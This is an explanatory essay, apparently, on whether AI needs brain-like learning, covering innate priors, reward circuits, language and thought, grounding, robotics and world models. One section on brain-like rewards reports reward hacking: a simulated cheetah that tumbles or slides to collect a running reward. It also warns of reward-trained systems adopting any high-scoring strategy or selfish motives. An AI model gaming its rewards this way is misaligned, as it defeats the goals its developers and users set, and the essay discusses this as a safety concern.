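The bottleneck is a problem for the claim that evolution is the brain's pretraining. The weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for frontier models, would fill 5 terabytes at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times the capacity of the genome. Evolution can't have passed down anything like a finished model of that size, but it could still have passed down a great deal if a small set of rules can produce a working network.

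### What a child might inherit

Researchers have proposed three things the genome could encode despite its limited capacity: basic knowledge of the world, circuits that work before any experience, and reward functions, which score outcomes as good or bad. A child may well inherit some of each.

Developmental psychologists use the term core knowledge for a small set of expectations about objects, agents and physics that appear in infancy. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) argues that machines need similar foundations to learn as people do. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) summarises the evidence from infants. At two months, babies already expect an object to move as one connected whole. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they can't tell a step from a cliff until about 18 months.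 Much of this is evidently learned. Even a two-month-old has been awake for several hundred hours, so an expectation that appears early is not necessarily inborn.

The evidence for circuits that work before experience is stronger, at least in animals. Mice defend themselves against a dark shape that expands overhead, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any. Which individual faces a monkey recognises depends on experience. Zador describes the inborn part as scaffolding that speeds up later learning. (The brain's maps of space seem to develop in a similar way.)

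His laboratory later tested whether a tiny "genome" can generate a working network. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network of about 636,000 parameters to read handwritten digits. They also trained a second network, 322 times smaller, to generate the first one's weights. Given the labels of two neurons, it returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to the result, and used the small one to set the large one's starting weights for the next round. With starting weights from the small network, the large network read 94% of new digits correctly before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

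This is good evidence that innate ability can fit through a narrow bottleneck, but weak evidence that it makes learning faster. On a harder task, recognising objects in colour photographs, the networks started at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as networks with random weights. Starting weights from the digit task slowed learning to recognise clothes. Weights from the photograph task sped up learning to read house numbers about as much as copying every trained weight would have, with 92 times fewer parameters. The method also has an advantage over evolution, because the "genome" learns directly from what the large network learned in its lifetime.

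Spiders and colts are also an awkward comparison for people, who are helpless at birth and spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Competence at birth therefore doesn't explain why humans learn fast.

Adam Marblestone thinks the brain starts mainly with reward functions. In Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says that machine learning researchers favour mathematically simple training goals, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may instead have produced many specific goals for different brain areas, active at different stages of development and together forming a curriculum. Reward functions also fit the genomic bottleneck, because a short rule can influence how trillions of synapses develop.

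### A learner and its built-in teacher

Marblestone takes much of his account from Steven Byrnes. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. Byrnes puts over 90% of the brain's volume in this learning subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the steering subsystem. It runs inborn reactions and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

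The theory relies on cortical uniformity, the idea that the neocortex has much the same structure throughout and can learn very different things depending on its inputs and training signals. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring. If squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, something else has to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status. Byrnes proposes that their steering subsystems reward different things.

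Core knowledge and a cortex that learns from scratch are rival theories, at least in their strong forms. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says Tenenbaum, Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject his view of the cortex. He rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it implies that the cortex has useful behaviour from the start.

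A steering subsystem of this kind needs senses of its own. A mouse's genome can't connect an escape reaction to the cortical neurons that represent a swooping bird, because neurons take on that role only through learning and it's impossible to predict which ones will. Instead, the brain has a second visual system, the superior colliculus, with inborn detectors for simple cues such as an expanding dark shape. But people also react to things that no inborn detector could recognise, such as jokes. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls thought assessors.

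1. An inborn circuit triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger along with stronger evidence of safety. Tickling by a parent gives a baby both.
2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, the thought assessor, receives signals from many neurons that represent learned concepts. It predicts whether the laughter circuit is about to fire.
3. What the laughter circuit then does shows whether the prediction was right. Connections that helped the prediction survive, and those that didn't help weaken.
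4. As the child acquires more abstract concepts, the assessor learns to respond to those as well, so a pun or an awkward remark can set it off without anyone being tickled.
5. The prediction goes back to the steering subsystem, which can now trigger laughter, and give out rewards, in response to a thought.

Describing the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone says there may be hundreds or thousands of such assessors. One would estimate how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict particular reactions such as crying or fleeing. Shame in front of an admired scientist could then come from an inborn reaction, although no gene encodes the concept of a scientist.

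Researchers have direct evidence for the inborn side of this example. Rats make ultrasonic calls at about 50 kilohertz when people tickle them, and the review *Rat tickling* found that 15 of 16 controlled experiments recorded more of these calls in tickled rats than in others. Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020), in *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, showed that the calls indicate how much an individual rat likes being tickled. In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes cites work that traced these calls to part of the midbrain, and experiments in which rats without a cortex played much like other rats. The human evidence is more mixed. According to BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter*, people who have seizures of laughter often have damage in the hypothalamus, which fits the theory, but others have damage in the frontal or temporal poles, which are parts of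 the cortex.

The rest is conjecture. Byrnes arrived at the danger-and-safety rule by introspection and says he can't identify the neurons that carry it out. Marblestone writes that researchers have found these circuits in rats, a stronger claim than Byrnes makes. Byrnes originally included a third condition, that the person must be in a social situation, but dropped it when he realised that, given his other views, it would mean autistic people never laugh. No one has yet observed a thought assessor learning to predict laughter.

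Other animals provide evidence for parts of the mechanism. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised version, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. Rewards in the brain can therefore depend on something the animal has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving a different compartment of the fly's learning centre, so a brain can run many training signals at once. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places the complicated inborn rules. These findings fit the theory, but they would also fit others, and Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

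### Curiosity as a reward

The best evidence that richer rewards help AI comes from agents rewarded for curiosity. Most reinforcement learning agents begin by acting at random and learn from whatever raises the score. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so random play almost never produces anything to learn from. Researchers solved this by giving the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. DeepMind's Agent57 used one novelty signal that resets with each playthrough and another that lasts throughout training. In 2020 it became the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark.

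However, Agent57 needed billions of frames of play to do this, so curiosity made hard games learnable but left the agent far less efficient than a person. Byrnes expects any brain-like AI to need a curiosity drive early in training, but doubts that curiosity is sufficient, because an agent that only seeks new patterns might study the shapes of clouds forever. Newborns also seem to have an inborn attraction to faces and speech, which directs their curiosity towards things worth learning about.

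### Taking human priors away

Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game to measure how much people rely on prior knowledge. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They made several versions with the same layout and solution, but changed the appearance or controls so that particular kinds of knowledge no longer helped. They recruited 120 new players for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

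| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as treats | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
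| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

The general assumptions mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't pick out objects, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key. In the hardest version they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

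Dubey and colleagues also trained a curiosity-driven agent on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Disguising the objects or the platforms made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge about either. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things were made to look different, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things. These results make it unlikely that the altered games were simply harder to see.

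But priors about appearance can't be the whole explanation. In a preliminary experiment with the undisguised version of the same smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million. At the same rate of pressing, the 20 minutes people took on the bigger game without their usual visual cues comes to around 65,000 presses, about a sixtieth of what the agent needed on the smaller game. People may have a better learning algorithm, or they may have been helped by knowledge they still had, for instance that games have goals, that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

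Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a game with a princess and some hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving human priors to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse by building human-like priors into an agent called EMPA. Tenenbaum and Gershman, who also co-wrote the 2017 argument for core knowledge, led the work. EMPA assumes that a game contains classes of objects, that some move or chase others, and that things change when objects touch. It also assumes that a player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

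Within those assumptions, EMPA looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of rules θ after some play is proportional to

p(observations | θ, actions) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the prior and the other factor measures how well the rules predict what happened. EMPA then explores by bringing together kinds of objects that it has never seen touch, and plans by simulating the game under its best current rules.

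Even with ten classes of object, EMPA's language can describe over 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. If all were equally likely, about 125 yes-or-no answers would be enough to single one out, and each collision can provide several of those answers. The prior makes learning fast because it rules out nearly everything else that could happen on a screen.

The researchers tested 300 people and EMPA on 90 games, with every object shown as a coloured block. They measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the levels completed per step. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, people and EMPA found a key and escaped from monsters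 on every level within 500 steps. DDQN needed 100,000 steps for the first four levels and hadn't completed the fifth after a million.

EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image, and its hypotheses were in the same language the designers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains open whether the approach would work in a world that matches its assumptions less closely. EMPA's performance also depended on exploration and planning as well as its priors. When the researchers replaced its exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, in many games it didn't win a single level.

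### Priors or a better algorithm?

Together, the two experiments make a good case that much of people's speed at new games comes from what they already know. If people lose much of their advantage without familiar cues, and a machine gains most of it from suitable priors, less of that advantage is left for an unknown learning algorithm to explain. But neither experiment shows that the priors are inborn. Adult players have decades of experience, including with video games, and Tsividis and colleagues explicitly leave open whether machines could learn such priors.

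Defenders of current methods think that pretraining already provides these priors. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of keys, ladders and monsters, and its quick learning from prompts is what you would expect from a learner with good priors. Frontier language models have also completed *Pokémon Red*, a long game with sparse rewards, though their training data probably included guides to it. If pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood learning, its data should be compared with what both of those used. But models trained on about as many words as a child encounters did little better than guessing on questions about everyday physical actions, so text seems to be an inefficient way to learn what infants pick up in months.

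Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning that ran over "countless quadrillions of individuals", with each animal's lifetime as an inner loop. Counting both loops, people need more data than their own lifetimes suggest. However, evolution could pass on no more than 750 megabytes, and each life added little information to natural selection beyond the number of surviving offspring. Evolution also can't have prepared anyone specifically for algebra or motorway driving. It could have provided general expectations, useful rewards or a good learning algorithm, but not the knowledge that modern skills require.

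Byrnes and Marblestone share a theory of the brain, but Byrnes, unlike Marblestone, thinks the learning algorithm accounts for most of the gap. He believes the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Such a learner builds a model of how the world works and uses it to plan. In his account, rewards mainly determine what an animal learns to want. Only a few rewards, such as curiosity and perhaps an interest in people and language, may be essential for intelligence. He excludes social instincts because some highly competent people seem to lack them.

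EMPA doesn't show which of the two views is right, because it combines strong priors with its own methods of exploring and planning. A better test would be to give several learning algorithms the same priors and experience, and compare how quickly they learn. If ordinary gradient descent then learned as quickly as people do, Byrnes would probably be wrong about the algorithm.

### Would brain-like rewards be safe?

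If future AI had a steering subsystem, its developers would have to decide what it rewards. In Asterisk, Marblestone warns that the challenge would be to design one that leads to prosocial motives instead of selfish ones. Byrnes argues that such an AI would be harder to make safe than today's language models. He says language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which also helps them interpret instructions roughly as a person would. A system that learns mainly from rewards lacks that help and may adopt any strategy that scores well.

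Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for running forward, and it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back instead. Cheetahs that started from a compressed "genome" learned only normal ways of running. Inherited structure may therefore discourage some such shortcuts, though this result comes from a single simple task.

The contrast with language models has weakened because developers now also train them with RLVR, which rewards results. But they do so after pretraining on human text, whereas a brain-like system might have its rewards from the beginning. Byrnes expects developers to give brain-like systems motives unlike any human's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance, unless someone works to prevent it. Human social instincts might be a better model, but nobody knows in enough detail how they work. Marblestone suggests comparing the steering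 circuits of related species that have different social instincts, but cautions that even a perfect understanding of how these instincts work in the human brain might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

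## Can a system understand the world from text, without a body?

Brain-like rewards require a body that can be fed, hurt or tickled. A language model has no body, and most of what it learns in pretraining comes from text, though frontier models also train on images and often on sound and video. Critics make two independent arguments about such a system. Some argue that it can't think, because language and thought depend on different parts of the human brain. Others argue that it can't know what its words mean, because meaning comes from sensing and acting.

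### Thinking without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that adults don't need language to think. Their evidence starts with the language network, a set of connected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonsense words. The network handles word meanings and grammar, and it responds to speech, writing and signing. But it doesn't respond when people do mathematics or logic, which activate a separate "multiple demand" network, or when they work out what someone else is thinking, which activates a third.

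Brain scans can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Better evidence comes from people with aphasia, who have lost some or all of their language through brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues cite many people with severe damage to both vocabulary and grammar who can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, follow what others believe and find their way around. According to The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who see the numbers 123 and 321 can recognise that, by the same pattern, 654 should follow 456. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people who could still make sense of pictured events, though neither could name a single picture aloud. In writing, one could name 24 pictures out of 60 and the other only 2.

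Some aphasia researchers disagree. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015), Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues compared 37 people who had aphasia after a stroke with 23 stroke patients whose language was normal. In arranging pictures to tell a story, people with aphasia scored 35% and the others 61%. In spotting what is missing from a drawing, which requires less reasoning, the two groups scored 49% and 69%, but the difference wasn't significant after adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, possibly through inner speech.

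That conclusion is shaky. The gap between the groups was only slightly wider on the reasoning task (26 percentage points instead of about 20), and people with aphasia had on average more than four times as much brain damage. A statistical adjustment may not fully correct for such a large difference, since a large stroke can also damage nearby areas that support reasoning. Baldo and colleagues also describe "Chelsea", a deaf woman who was not exposed to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but much worse on those that required reasoning. Her case suggests that language may help reasoning develop, though she had presumably also missed much ordinary teaching and conversation. Fedorenko and colleagues treat language's role in that development as an open question.

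*Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reviews research on 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe form, which impairs every aspect of language. They fell into three groups, whose other mental abilities ranged from almost normal to severely impaired. The patients with almost normal abilities in other areas matter most here, because even one person who reasons well without language shows that reasoning doesn't require it. Group averages are relevant to the weaker claim that language makes reasoning easier, which remains plausible.

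### Does it follow that language models can't think?

Zador and colleagues cite the separate language network as a reason to doubt that training on language covers enough of what intelligence involves. Benjamin Riley went further in an article for The Verge. According to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a rebuttal published online, Riley used Fedorenko's work to argue that systems based on language are incapable of thinking. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

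1. In people, language and thought are separate abilities that depend on separate brain systems.
2. A language model is a model of language.
3. It therefore has the first ability without the second.

In the first step, "language" means a brain system that handles words and grammar, but in the second it means text, which people produce using everything they know. A published proof contains the results of mathematical reasoning, and a detective story contains clues to who committed the murder. A network that can work out the next line of the proof, or the murderer's name, will predict the text better. Pretraining doesn't restrict the network to the kinds of computation that the brain's language areas perform.

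Evidence from aphasia shows how the human brain divides its work, but a model that learns from text might divide it differently, or not at all. In people, understanding computer code relies mainly on the multiple demand network, as mathematics does. Language models write code and solve open problems in mathematics, so they evidently do more than the human language network does. They may also develop their own division of work. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that applied the neuroscientists' comparison of sentences and nonsense to 18 language models and found units that respond selectively to language.

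The dissociation between language and thought shows that fluency is poor evidence of thought. Some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently and grammatically, and a model could write convincingly about a problem it can't solve. Tests of the model's reasoning, rather than evidence from brain anatomy, can show whether it can solve the problem.

### Do language models work like the brain's language network?

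Critics would have a better case if language models turned out to resemble the language network and nothing else. Researchers have compared the two in dozens of experiments, most of which follow the same steps:

1. A person listens to a story while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The researchers run the same story through a language model and save its internal activity at each word, a list x of hundreds or thousands of numbers.
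3. For each place in the brain, they fit a linear formula, ŷ = w·x + b, which predicts the activity there from the model's numbers.
4. They test the formula on parts of the story that they didn't use to fit it.

Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers usually compare a model's score with an estimate of the best score any model could achieve. On this measure, the strongest transformers explain close to 100% of the explainable variation, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. Models that predict the next word better also tend to predict brain activity better, and *Scale matters* found that models with billions of parameters fit better than those with millions. However, the fit peaks early in training. Models keep getting better at reasoning long after that, so later training seems to add abilities that the language network doesn't have.

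*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) argues that brains and language models have arrived at the same kind of code, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a word in its context, without separate stores for grammar and meaning. In one of the studies it reviews, researchers used electrodes in people's brains to record activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. The internal activity of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, predicted this brain activity far better than traditional linguistic categories such as phonemes and parts of speech.

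Nastase and colleagues caution that a successful prediction shows that the model and the brain both encode certain features of the story, but not that they use the same architecture or algorithm. (Ice-cream sales predict how many people go swimming, because both depend on the weather.) *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) likewise argues that prediction scores aren't enough.

A harder test uses sentences that contain nearly the same words but differ in who did what to whom. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people as they read 108 such sentences, some of which swapped the roles of, say, a director and a cameraman. Another 502 people rated how similar in meaning pairs of sentences were. The researchers then checked whether sentences that a model treated as similar also produced similar activity in the language network. The table gives the correlations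 for pairs that share most of their words.

| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Internal activity of transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between its words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings grouped by role (who acted, on what) | 0.070 | 0.698 |

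Transformers matched the brain better than the model that ignored word order, but worse than both models with explicit roles. When Fodor and colleagues included all 5,778 pairs, most of which use different words, transformers did almost as well as the model that groups words by role. High scores in other studies may therefore come largely from the meanings of individual words. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) supports this explanation, since the part of a model's activity that carries meaning predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than the part that carries syntax.

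All the brain correlations are small. eLife's editors called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled. The study also doesn't show that language models fail to understand who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to label the roles for one version of their model. A transformer can apparently identify the roles correctly even though they have little influence on its overall representation of a sentence.

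Brain recordings may also help improve models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that researchers raised the reasoning accuracy of ten language models by up to 13 percentage points when they shifted the models' internal activity in directions shared with brain scans. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes "brain-tuning", which trains a model to match recorded brain activity more closely. These methods use the brain as a source of training signals without changing the transformer's architecture. That architecture may also be more like a brain than critics assume. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, points to several proposals for how neurons could implement a transformer, and considers it an open question whether the brain uses something similar.

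### How do words get their meaning?

A model might reason well without understanding what it is reasoning about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this objection its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar symbols with other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad argued that some symbols must be connected to things in the world through the senses, a connection researchers call grounding.

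Harnad didn't think every word needs its own grounding. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one the first time they see it. In 2016 Harnad and colleagues analysed dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words, or 500 in a dictionary of 50,000, were enough to define all the rest. A model trained on text alone has no grounding for even those words, but a model that also trains on captioned images links words to how things look, as did even the small network that learned nouns from one child's head camera.

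Pictures can't supply everything, though. Zador and colleagues use the word "heavy" as an example. A child has spent months picking things up before learning the word, so the child connects it with how lifting feels, whereas a language model has learned only which words "heavy" tends to occur with.

Critics who say that seeing isn't enough often cite an experiment on kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963). They raised the kittens in darkness and, from the age of 8 to 12 weeks, put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness. Its movements turned a bar that carried the other kitten in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things but only one controlled what it saw. After about 30 hours, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided an apparent drop. The passengers didn't reach out,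 and they stepped towards the apparent drop about as often as towards the shallow side.

The passengers had seen the world but had not learned to guide their feet by sight. They recovered after two days of moving freely in the light, so passive viewing had delayed the skill without ruining their ability to learn it. The experiment is good evidence that animals need to act to coordinate vision and movement, but it offers little evidence about whether a system must have moved before it can understand sentences about movement.

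### Animals act first and speak later

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed recent version of the argument. It defines a world model as an internal model of the environment's hidden states and of how actions change them. Animals build theirs by acting, and human children later attach words to a model that already works. AI developers usually do the reverse. Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers often build these on a pretrained language model, so language provides the framework and action is added last.

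Pezzulo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that is told "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To obey, the robot needs to know where the cup is, whether the cup is within reach, how hard to grip it and what will happen if it falls. People already know all this when they learn the word "fragile". A robot that starts from language has to connect the word to the right grip afterwards.

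They describe several brain systems that ground an animal's model of the world. One, the brain's map of space, seems to start out partly organised, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. Other systems detect affordances, the actions a situation makes possible. A monkey can climb a branch but a cow can't, so affordances depend on the body as well as the object. In the proposed account, a pathway through the upper part of the visual system works out several possible actions at once. These actions compete, and the choice between them depends partly on information about the identity and value of objects, which comes from a lower pathway and the frontal cortex. The brain also predicts affordances that don't exist yet, as when a monkey walks out along a branch to get within reach of fruit.

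Animals also choose what to perceive. Researchers can measure the value of looking or touching by expected information gain:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the action

Suppose a closed carton is equally likely to be full or empty, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Looking at it again provides no information about which it is, while lifting it provides the whole bit. The brain's noradrenaline system helps regulate this kind of exploration by raising arousal and the rate of learning when there is something to find out. A model in pretraining cannot choose actions that would reduce its uncertainty in this way.

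Regulating their bodies gives animals a reason to explore. The brain predicts what the body will need and acts in advance, whether by sweating or by buying an umbrella. It must infer hidden conditions, such as a lack of energy, from signals inside the body, much as it infers the position of a cup from light. This regulation gives the animal its own measure of good and bad outcomes, whereas a developer has to supply one to an AI system.

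Finally, an animal has to know which events it has caused. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory areas, which use it to cancel the expected effects of the movement. The world seems to stay still when you turn your eyes, but it appears to jump if you push gently on one eyeball through the lid, because the brain didn't command that movement. A system that learns only from recorded video never gets a copy of the command, so it is harder for the system to separate what the person holding the camera did from what would have happened anyway.

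It's less clear that AI needs to learn the way animals do. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also concede that active and passive learning might produce similar representations in some domains, such as space, and that neuroscience doesn't yet offer a method precise enough for engineers to follow. They show convincingly that animals and AI systems learn in different orders, but they present no experiment in which a machine that acted first understood language better.

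### What can a learner know without the relevant sense?

People born blind provide a partial test, because they learn about colour without seeing it. When researchers ask them to rate the similarity of colours by name, many put orange close to red and far from blue, and their ratings roughly form the usual colour wheel. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021) that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. Yet both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar judgments about invented objects. The philosopher John Locke had expected that blind people might memorise facts about colour but would never understand it.

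Language can evidently convey much of the structure of a sense that someone lacks. But blind people have other senses and bodies, so these findings don't show that a learner could do without senses or a body entirely.

Language models are a more extreme case. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a significant match between how text-trained models represent colour words and a standard map of how similar colours look to people. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of colours, given as numerical codes, and of musical notes, given as frequencies. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, which places notes an octave apart close together because they sound alike. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, wasn't consistently better at colour than its text-only predecessor.

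The match is weaker for action. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed most on qualities such as emotional tone, less on the senses, and least on movement (for instance, how much a word involves the hands or feet). Critics would expect this pattern if text carried some kinds of knowledge much better than others. Models trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities, which suggests that more kinds of data can fill some of the gaps.

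In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers" that have never sensed anything but can still think about mathematics or their own existence. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses can't by itself prove that it doesn't think or understand, though Chalmers doesn't conclude from this that it does. His argument works against the claim that all thought requires a body. It leaves open how much a pure thinker could learn about physical objects such as cups, and a being that can do only mathematics falls well short of general intelligence.

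Even Nastase and colleagues, who defend language models as models of the brain, suspect that models will learn more human-like representations as they become more embodied and social. They note that an infant can act on its surroundings and watch what happens, while a model in pretraining only receives whatever text comes next.

### How well do robots cope in unfamiliar homes?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers find chess and logic easy but struggle with walking or recognising a face, which people do without effort. He attributed this to evolution, which has spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Zador and colleagues say that this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, still holds. They write that the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and regularly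 needs help.

The critics attribute part of the problem to robots' bodies. An animal's body and brain evolved together, so the body helps control movement. Muscles and tendons store and release energy like springs, which leaves less for the nervous system to do. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which detect slipping and texture as well as pressure. Most robots are rigid, and separate teams usually design the hardware and the control system. Better training won't let a robot feel a cup slipping if its gripper has no sensor for it.

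Robots may also be behind because they have had little data to learn from. The internet contains trillions of words but few recordings of forces and joint movements, and Pezzulo and colleagues note that such data is expensive to collect and process. If data is the main bottleneck, ordinary robots with ordinary learning methods should keep improving as companies collect more of it, but if the main bottleneck is the robots' bodies, progress should stall until the hardware changes.

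Results from 2025 favour the data explanation. The company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from wheeled, two-armed robots working in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In homes it had never seen, it put dishes in the sink and tidied clothes away, though it made plenty of mistakes. As the number of training homes grew towards 100, its performance in unfamiliar homes approached that of a version trained in the test homes. Leaving out the web data reduced performance most when the robot had to handle unfamiliar kinds of object. Knowledge from text and pictures therefore helped a robot to act, even though its developers had built the system in the order that Pezzulo and colleagues criticise.

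A later model from the same company, π*0.6, supports the critics' view that practice teaches things that watching doesn't, as it did for the kittens. Its developers let it learn from its own attempts as well as from human demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work it completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The model made these gains with a conventional network, though.

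Reliability over a whole chore was much lower. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, the winning system, based on π0.5, scored 26%, including partial credit. Robots have probably improved since then, but in October 2026 Zador and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes".

More data may fix that, even if robots don't learn as children do. In November 2025 another company, Generalist, announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects, and reported that performance improved predictably with more data, as it does for language models. By comparison, a four-year-old can help clear the table after about 16,000 waking hours.

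## How does the brain predict what its actions will do, and can machines copy it?

To clear a table without breaking anything, a person or a robot needs a world model, meaning a way to predict roughly what each movement will do. Several critics of scaling, most prominently Yann LeCun, consider this the main thing that language models lack. Engineers have built several kinds of machine around world models, so the idea can be judged by their results.

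### Planning with a world model

Formally, a world model consists of the environment's hidden state, z, and a transition rule, p(z_next | z, action), which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The state is hidden because the senses provide only clues to it.

Suppose a robot has to carry a glass from the counter to the table, and can't see whether the glass is full. The short route takes one step across a rug, where the robot spills a full glass 30% of the time. The long route takes two steps, and the robot spills a full glass 5% of the time. An empty glass can't spill. The robot earns 10 points for arriving without a spill, loses 10 for a spill, and loses 1 for every step. It can plan by using the transition rule to predict the possible outcomes of each route and averaging the points.

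| | Glass is full | Glass is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| The long way | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

If p is the probability that the glass is full, crossing the rug is worth 9 − 6p points and taking the long way is worth 8 − p. The robot should therefore cross the rug only if p is below 0.2.

Reinforcement learning can also work without a model, by trying actions and remembering which ones earned rewards. A model helps when the goal changes. If someone is in a hurry and each step loses 6 points instead of 1, the rug becomes the better route even with a full glass (−2 points against −3). A robot with a model can work this out at once, while a robot without one has to practise again and risk more spills.

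### Maps in the brain

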